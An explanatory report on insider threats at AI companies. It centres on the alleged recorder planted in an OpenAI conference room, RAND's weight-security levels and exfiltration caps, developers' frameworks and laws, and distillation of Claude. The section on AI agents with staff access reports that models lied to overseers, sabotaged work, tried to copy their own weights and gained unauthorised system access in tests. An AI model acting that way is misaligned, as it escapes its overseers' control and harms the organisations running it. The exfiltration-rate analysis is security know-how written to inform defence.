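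Between 24 and 30 September, Alfozan allegedly used his wife's account with a chatbot, which prosecutors have not named, to work out how to build a recorder. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the questions covered starting a recording when somebody speaks, saving compressed sound to a memory card, encrypting the card, recovering the recordings from it later, and listening live through a web browser.

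A USB port supplies power, so a recorder plugged into a television does not need a battery. Prosecutors say Alfozan also set up the device not to appear in the television's settings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The contents were encrypted, so anyone who found the device would not easily learn what it had recorded.

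If the recorder only stored sound, whoever planted it had to come back for the card, and OpenAI stopped the theft by unplugging the device. If it also transmitted, up to two days of executives' conversations could have left the building. OpenAI told Forlini that the device could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring, which suggests that it did transmit. But as of 13 October, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked.

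OpenAI called the device sophisticated. The FBI's photograph shows the brand name of Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronic parts to hobbyists and developers. The device could still be sophisticated, because cheap parts can run complex software. If the allegations about the chatbot are true, one engineer built the device in a few days with an AI model's help and did not need an intelligence service to supply it.

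Alfozan also allegedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars, and where executives met outside partners. Prosecutors say he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which company officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described by Reuters in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

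After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the conference room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room with his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder inside. If prosecutors can prove this, the bag will be hard for the defence to explain, because it would connect him to that kind of device without inferring why he was in the conference room.

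### The Saudi contacts and the bail dispute

Officials who announced the arrest made claims that went beyond the charge. FBI director Kash Patel said the recorder was there to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the case to a global race. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings.

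In a memorandum submitted to the court on 18 October, prosecutors said that Alfozan had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", apparently in agreement. He said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, about getting an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

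These messages show someone trying to recruit an engineer, which foreign companies and governments do openly. No published message shows the royal asking for OpenAI's secrets. The timing is still awkward for Alfozan, because prosecutors say the two were in contact as late as 5 October, the day he allegedly looked behind the television. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

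The prosecutors' immediate aim was to keep him in jail. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His wife and infant son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover his whole bond. Magistrate judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and ordered him detained on 19 October.

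Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told the court that Alfozan and his wife planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and that his citizenship interview was due in November. Pernik said Alfozan would put up almost all his assets, about $1 million, and that his wife was willing to return.

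If he did buy the tickets that early, they are weak evidence that he planned to escape after planting a recorder. He could still have planned to record meetings shortly before a move he had already arranged.

Judge Tse released Alfozan on 24 November, saying the government had only a case about intercepting conversations and telling prosecutors that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Alfozan had to pay $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. His new lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly treating their investigation as complete,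 according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

On the day Tse released Alfozan, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files. In October, OpenAI had said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, since a company has many other kinds of confidential documents. OpenAI's statement also came in the first days of a public investigation, so it does not clear him.

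In early December, prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition of his release and will not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

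Some former employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, and feared that a foreign government could get sensitive information fairly easily.

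Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which the company kept in a single repository, or "monorepo". This common arrangement lets engineers reuse and change each other's work, but it also let anyone with access see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

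The repository's size gave it some accidental protection, because an intruder would have had trouble finding anything useful in it. But as the five people pointed out, AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in defences against insiders and hostile states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

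The critics are anonymous, and some may be describing practices that have since changed. But OpenAI's reply that it has restricted access suggests that access used to be wider, at least for some research. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. A company competing with other AI developers would be unlikely to move that many engineers if its managers thought the existing protections were good enough.

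Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The August reassignment is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but it does not show whether the engineers fixed the problems staff had complained about.

### How AI search can get around compartments

A workplace AI search tool usually has access to a company's documents, messages and calendars. When an employee asks a question, software retrieves the most relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. If the software searches with its own broad access, it can breach compartments by revealing the contents of a file that the employee could not have opened. A safer design retrieves only what that employee has permission to see.

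Even the safer design can weaken compartments in practice. Companies have many files that somebody shared too widely without anyone noticing. An employee who did not know such a file existed would not have opened it, but a search tool can bring it up in response to a vague question.

The tool can also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. Suppose one calendar shows that a conference room is busy on Tuesday at ten, a travel plan shows that a foreign delegation arrives on Monday, and a team's notes list the executives preparing for the visit. Many employees might reasonably have access to each of these. From all three, a person with a recorder could work out which room to choose and when. Compartments work poorly against this because no single document that the company could lock contains the sensitive fact. Pelton's survey of Soviet signals posed the same problem for NSA, but the agency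 had commissioned the survey and knew who was writing it, while an AI tool can compile one for any employee who asks.

Nothing in the published allegations suggests that OpenAI's tools showed Alfozan anything beyond his permissions. If he asked the questions that prosecutors describe, the weakness was more likely that an engineer's ordinary permissions gave access to a good deal of information about where executives met.

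A company can reduce the risk by keeping leaders' calendars and travel plans out of the search index, though this makes scheduling meetings less convenient. It can also review the questions employees type into the search tool. A normal access log shows only that someone opened a calendar, while a typed question often reveals why they wanted it. An engineer might need a room's capacity to book a meeting, but would seldom need to know which executives will meet Saudi ministers. Reviewing questions works best as a detection method, since an insider who knows about it can ask in vaguer terms.

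### Comparison with Weisband

Weisband's roving job gave him an excuse to spend time in places where he had no particular business. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no reason to be near the executive room, and they rely on cameras to show that he was there. Even with cameras, Arlington Hall would have had trouble making the same case against Weisband, because the footage would have shown a language adviser walking to a colleague's desk.

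Both cases also involve spoken information. Weisband asked follow-up questions after briefings, which is impossible with a recorder, but a recorder captures every word, and the person who planted it does not have to understand the discussion at the time. The choice of room also matters because executives need to know about many projects at once, so their meetings bring together secrets that the company otherwise keeps apart. Colonel Hayes's monthly status report was the equivalent at Arlington Hall.

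Weisband walked the floor for years to find out who knew what. The alleged searches at OpenAI would have given an engineer some of the same information in seconds, without anyone wondering why he wanted it. A colleague could refuse Weisband the Hayes report, but a software tool will answer any question that no rule blocks. The tool can also keep an exact record of the questions, while NSA never had such a record of Weisband's conversations.

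The biggest difference is the speed of discovery. Weisband lasted more than five years at Arlington Hall, while OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was installed. Part of the credit belongs to the company, which employed a team to look for hidden devices. The method also mattered, because a sweep can find a recorder but not what someone remembers. The two-day figure is for only one device, and nobody outside the company knows how often its team checks each room or what it has missed.

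Weisband was already a Soviet agent when he arrived, but nobody has shown that Alfozan worked for anyone other than OpenAI. Alfozan's alleged messages with the Saudi royal began in 2025, the year he joined the company, but a job offer does not show that he was told to spy. The present evidence does not justify calling him a penetration agent.

Benson found no record that the Army had looked for a leak in 1948. But OpenAI told the FBI and kept the discovery quiet for a few days so it could use a camera to see who came back for the recorder.

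The government also had an easier charge to bring, without the secrecy problem that kept Weisband's work out of court. To convict Alfozan of interception, prosecutors need to prove that he used or tried to use the recorder, and they can probably do that without revealing what the executives were discussing.

### The seven controls at OpenAI

Physical zones are the most relevant safeguard in this case. A lock that opened only for people with business in the executive room would have made the recorder much harder to plant, and a door log would have shown who went in. A camera inside would have helped too, as OpenAI evidently concluded afterwards. These measures are easier to adopt than closing off research teams, because few people need to use the room. They would not keep out everyone who might carry a device, since OpenAI also used the room for briefings with government officials and business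 partners. A zone therefore also needs regular sweeps, and it was a sweep that found the recorder.

OpenAI's handling of the room after the discovery is harder to judge. Forlini calls Alfozan's return on 5 October a continued breakdown in security, because OpenAI had said it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, put him on leave and took his equipment. That is fair if the restrictions were already in force. But it would be odd for a man who had just been put on leave to walk back into the executive room, and the new camera suggests that OpenAI expected a visitor. OpenAI may have left the room open on purpose and cut off his access only after filming him. In that case the risk was small because the recorder was already gone, although the alleged second device shows that he could have used another room in the meantime.

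Compartments would have helped at an earlier stage. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the incident as a reason to limit employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Splitting up the code repository would not have stopped the recorder, but hiding where and when executives met, which most engineers do not need to know, would have slowed the search for a room. Someone who worked in the building could still have found out by watching the door.

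Logging with review seems to have helped after the discovery. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who planted it, though it has not explained which records the models relied on. An earlier review of staff questions might have flagged the alleged search about Saudi ministers. But the questions about building a recorder went to an outside chatbot through his wife's account, which the company's logs would not ordinarily have covered.

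Limits on copying data out of company systems do not apply to sound. A recorder can store speech on its own card or send it over its own connection, so monitoring staff laptops would not catch it. Limits on copying might have stopped the alleged Dropbox uploads and Ding's, but not the photographs.

Two-person authorisation would help little here, because someone planting a bug would not ask for approval. OpenAI could require an escort for anyone without business in the room, but that would be part of guarding the zone.

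Vetting probably would not have stopped Alfozan in 2025. He had degrees from two leading American universities, five years at another large technology company and permanent residence since 2020. An investigator would have learned very little from his nationality, because AI companies recruit from all over the world. The messages that prosecutors find suspicious were on a private WhatsApp account, and most may date from after he was hired. A rule requiring employees to report approaches from foreign officials might have revealed the job offer, if he had obeyed it.

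Alfozan was going on parental leave and had not resigned, so departure checks had not begun. Companies have little reason to treat such leave as a departure, and it would be unfair to do so routinely. It might be reasonable to suspend access to the most sensitive systems during any long absence, which would not single anyone out. OpenAI moved faster than Google once it had a suspect. Google left Ding's network access in place for three weeks after questioning him, while OpenAI suspended Alfozan's access, collected his equipment and dismissed him within nine days of finding the recorder.

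## Model weights: what an insider would need and what companies promise

An insider who wants a model's weights has to get a file out of the company. Pelton could sell what he remembered of NSA's work six months after leaving, but nobody can memorize a model. Some published models have about a trillion weights, and reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, so a recorder hidden in a meeting room could not have captured OpenAI's weights either.

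### One large file

Hearing about a model is also no substitute for having its weights. Moscow could abandon a cipher after hearing that Arlington Hall was reading it, but a rival who hears that a company has built a very good model still has to build its own, which is expensive. RAND (2024), the study that most later work on protecting weights builds on, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

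A copy of the file, however, is complete. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, the trained model is the entire product for many companies, and a competitor who had it could run or adapt it at almost no extra cost. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, but could probably infer it from the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the training methods, so the thief may get part of the research knowledge too.

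RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases the developer had trusted outsiders with a copy.

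To steal a model's weights, an insider would need permission to read the file, a route out of the company's systems, and enough time to send the file along it. RAND's list of urgent priorities includes keeping every copy on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Limiting the number of systems is fairly easy for training and research but harder for serving customers, because a popular model has to run in many data centres, some of which use rented chips.

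RAND suggests three ways to let staff work with the weights without being able to copy them. The company can allow access only through software that its security team has checked, which accepts a question and returns an answer. It can let trusted researchers run any program on the machine that holds the weights, but limit how much data comes back. Or it can keep the weights on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. The last arrangement assumes that people can carry out very little in their heads or on paper, which is safe to assume for weights but not for research knowledge. RAND warns that many common tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user the full weights, so they don't fit any of the three arrangements.

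### How long a copy would take

The size of the file gives the defender an advantage that NSA never had with Pelton's memory or Weisband's conversations. A cap on the data leaving a system also limits how fast anyone can steal from it, whatever method they use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

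A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (another name for weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Dividing that size by the bytes allowed out per day gives the number of days a thief would need to copy the whole model, even if no legitimate data used up any of the daily limit.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for anyone to download in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters stored at about one byte each, so the file is about a terabyte. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit on outgoing data. At that rate, copying out the whole file would take about 285 years.

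That figure is too reassuring, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work well with their weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte, and Moonshot released a later version of Kimi K2 mostly in that form. Many large models also consist of parts that work semi-independently, so even a quarter of the file might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. The last column of the table uses that assumption.

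| Permitted outflow | Full file (1,000 GB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, on a line carrying one gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the file a year (50 GB) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 GB a month | 83 years | 42 years | 8 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

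A cap works if it makes theft take longer than the model stays valuable, or long enough for somebody to notice. A delay of two years probably meets the first condition for a commercial product. Two months is too short, so the cap would then depend on somebody reading the logs.

Caps also have to apply to the total across all accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, and that a company might limit the number of such accounts to 50. One dishonest researcher would need decades to copy a trillion-parameter model. But all 50 quotas together would allow 50 gigabytes a month, enough for a four-bit copy in ten months. Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire, but one intruder might control many accounts, and so might an administrator like Snowden.

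A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. Suppose ten million people a day each receive 2,000 words from a chatbot. At about six bytes a word, that is 120 gigabytes a day, so the service sends out more than the size of the weights file every nine days. A cap that allows this traffic would not by itself stop a slow theft hidden within it. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about caps for this reason. Some thought them an excellent tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought them both useless and harmful.

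Researchers have since suggested ways around the problem. Ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its model's answers and set a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, with a design in which the most capable model only answers very short questions from a weaker model, which writes the customer's full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes recomputing a model's answers to check that nothing else is hidden in them. It also recommends that servers send messages only in reply to requests, and that companies check the identity of staff with special access and be able to revoke that access quickly. These proposals should help, but a popular public service will probably always be harder to cap than a research system.

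### RAND's five levels

RAND built its scale from interviews with 32 people, of whom fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and only two were specialists in insider threats. The study lists 38 possible routes to a model's weights, in nine groups, and attackers have used nearly all of them successfully against real organisations. One group covers people and includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", or getting one's own agent hired, as Soviet intelligence in effect did with Weisband. Other groups include eavesdropping and planting portable devices, which prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI.

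The interviewees rated how feasible each route was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. RAND then worked out what a company would need to stop each grade. It placed each measure at the level of the weakest attackers who could realistically use the route it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about staff and access |
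|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limit access to the groups that need it, and log access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; record every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all; screening every six months for staff with access; several people approve each copy |
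| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Caps on outflow built into hardware; no phones near the weights; closer monitoring of people with direct access |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 and still have little protection against one of its own engineers. SL2 does help somewhat by keeping weights off laptops, which blocks the kind of copying that Ding did with Google's documents.

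At SL3, the first level that covers insiders, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights under a data cap, at most 50 should have direct access inside an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make a copy. Each new copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief security officer. Some interviewees thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease this dispute, because a researcher who can use the model without reading the weights hardly counts as having access to them.

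Both RAND studies group disgruntled employees with criminal gangs. That is reasonable for budgeting if, as RAND thinks, defending against either costs about the same, but it could mislead a company about how well protected it is. A company that has spent its whole SL3 budget on keeping gangs from breaking in has done little about an engineer who already has inside access.

Several SL4 measures address problems that NSA still had after Snowden, such as unlocked server racks. At this level, even two employees together cannot reach the machines without a further check. Hardware protects the monitoring logs, so an administrator cannot erase them. Changes to the software that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to notice a malicious one.

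The SL5 cap is a fixed 50 gigabytes a month, while the SL4 cap is a share of the file, 5 percent a year in RAND's example. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the SL5 cap allows twelve times as much data out as the SL4 cap, and the two are equal only for a 12-terabyte file. This difference matters less than it seems, because a company at SL5 must also meet SL4's requirements, and several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network. But a company that adopted only the fixed cap would have a weak limit on a model of this size.

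RAND's security levels describe the measures its interviewees thought necessary, and RAND does not offer them as a standard that a company can pass or fail. The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the two highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state.

### Work on SL4 and SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, in particular a device that could run a model for customers without ever releasing its weights. RAND thought such measures might take about five years to develop and urged companies to start early.

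Current best practice still falls short, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, wants American AI companies to be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. It doubts that, without a special effort, the industry will get there before AI can automate much of AI research. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national programme, partly because AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers. If that is right, a defence that stopped criminals in 2024 may not stop them now, even if the company has kept up every measure on the list.

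The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets more detailed requirements for the top level. The company keeps its models in "weight enclaves", protected areas with physical limits on outgoing data, so that the limits hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Systems that need a lot of data from the model, such as those that process its answers, move inside the enclave. The standard says this approach works only when the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise, as would be the case for the chatbot with ten million users, a company needs different controls.

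Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to research knowledge, expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for research knowledge than for weights, because restrictions on ideas affect everybody's conversations and travel, not just the people who handle a file. They suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its research knowledge at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. That would be a sensible way to protect files, but it would do very little about someone like Weisband, whose most damaging information could be passed on in conversation.

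### Anthropic's standard and the insiders it left out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own scale, called AI Safety Levels. It first activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two levels differ in how they cover insiders.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out a standard meant to make models harder to misuse and to prevent anyone from illicitly obtaining their weights. The company applied it to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, in anticipation of models that might need it. In its public announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

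On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state, and Anthropic recorded the change as a minor revision. An employee counted as a sophisticated insider, whatever their skill, if they had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

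Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued soon after the release that the change might not be minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees could get such access, and it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could protect itself against criminal gangs under the narrower standard, since gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account.

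That second argument is strong, and RAND's study supports it. RAND designed the insider measures at SL3 partly to stop outsiders who pose as staff. The timing also looks bad. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a danger threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, so narrowing the definition of those safeguards made them easier to meet.

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders is easier to defend for those who work for a state, as Weisband did and any modern successor would. RAND puts the main operations of state agencies at SL4 and SL5, so a company that claimed to stop them at an intermediate level would be making a promise it could not keep. The case for excluding everybody else with access to the weights is weaker, because RAND expected companies at SL3 to handle ordinary insiders, such as an angry engineer with no foreign backing. But the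 company did more than it promised, since two-person authorisation and outflow limits work against an engineer with access whether or not the policy covers insiders.

Anthropic has rewritten the policy since then. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as a voluntary framework and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Four revisions followed, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to the policy page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December. The company publishes marked-up copies showing what changed between versions, so outsiders can at least see any further change made in a footnote. Nothing prevents the company from making another such change as long as the promise remains voluntary.

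### What the other developers promised

Google DeepMind tied its promises to RAND's scale, so outsiders can look up what each level involves. Its framework of February 2025 recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the recommended minimum for models that could help build weapons of mass destruction included no insider protection. The Ding case shows that the company logged staff uploads as early as 2022, so its actual security may well be stricter.

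OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls for any model that reached its "High" capability category, though it did not use RAND's levels. One of its principles was to limit each employee's access to what their job needs. For the "Critical" category above that, the company said it would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Former OpenAI employees described to Reuters a code repository open to far more people than needed it, which is a failure of the access principle. OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights.

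Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to limit access to a core research team for models that Meta rated high-risk, and to a small number of experts for models that it rated critical. For critical models it also promised protection against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to decide how much security is too expensive. At that time Meta published the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so it had less reason than other companies to guard them.

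These promises are hard to rank. Anthropic gave the most detail about which insiders it meant to stop and received the most criticism for it, while a vaguer promise to limit access gives critics little to check. A useful comparison would need two measures that RAND's scale quantifies, the number of employees who can read each company's weights and the amount of data that can leave the systems holding them.

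### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep the model and the computers it runs on adequately secure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and companies that do not sign it must show in some other way that they meet the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

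Companies that accept the safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. That goes further than RAND's SL2. The recommended measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and a register of every device and place where the weights are stored. The code also treats the model as a possible insider, and asks companies to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

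California took a lighter approach with SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. These companies must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not say how strong the security must be, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since they can be fined for breaking any specific commitment. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

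SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied the weights and gave them to a foreign government, the company would apparently have no duty under that definition to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed, when it would be too late to recover the file.

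The newest promises have no legal force. On 29 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's staff found the recorder, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of it as "police yourselves".

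The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, cover what the models might do but not employees or stolen weights. The outside audit would still be valuable if companies extended it to security. After Snowden, it took outside auditors to find that NSA had declared some reforms complete when they were not. An AI company has the same reasons to trust its own claim that its weights are safe.

### AI agents with staff access

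The accord does ask companies to make sure that their models do not break into other systems, and a model that works inside a company with an employee's permissions raises much the same problem as an insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that US government programmes against insiders leave a gap because most define an insider as a person. In tests, models have lied to their overseers, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in contrived tests does not show what models will do at work, but real incidents have followed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discussed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet,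 and they were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic attributed this partly to its own operational security and partly to the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model evades both. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, which overstates the similarity. A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does afterwards, which no employer can do with a person. But a company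 may also run thousands of copies of the same model, all of which would share any flaw.

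## Safety teams: what they know and what walls around them cost

A safety team's knowledge is harder to secure than a weights file. The team has to look into many projects to judge which ones are dangerous, and its members keep much of what they learn in their heads. Isolating the team protects those secrets, but it can also keep the team from seeing the work it is supposed to check.

### What safety staff know

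Safety staff usually work with a model before customers do. They often test a version that the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would prefer that version to the one on sale. An insider would still have to copy its weights or smuggle out access to it, so the controls on weights protect this version fairly well.

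Test results are much easier to carry. A team that checks whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has to record where it did. That record might be a few pages long, and a criminal could learn from it which requests are worth trying. The test questions need protection too, because a later model trained on them may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

Safety staff also know how the safeguards work and which weaknesses the company has not fixed yet. A leaked weakness can do serious harm, but the company already knows about it and can repair it.

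Finally, safety teams know how the company detects misuse, including which patterns its software looks for and which accounts it is watching. This knowledge is the closest match to what Weisband betrayed, because monitoring may stop working once its targets learn of it, as Arlington Hall's codebreaking did when Moscow changed its ciphers in 1948.

Arlington Hall's analysts noticed when messages became unreadable, but an AI company might not notice when misusers learn how to avoid its monitors. The monitors would flag fewer suspicious accounts, and managers might take that as good news.

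### The accounts that copied Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described a case in which the company's monitoring worked. It accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

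By Anthropic's count, the three developers used about 24,000 fake accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

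A single request from these accounts could look harmless. Anthropic noticed the copying because of its volume, repetition and focus on the few abilities most useful for training a model. It then used technical details of the requests to work out who was behind them, and in DeepSeek's case it says it traced accounts to particular researchers.

This account comes from a competitor that also favours tighter limits on chip sales to China, and it contains little detail about the underlying evidence. But Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar claim that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' answers.

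Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see the whole process, from collecting answers to launching a product. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

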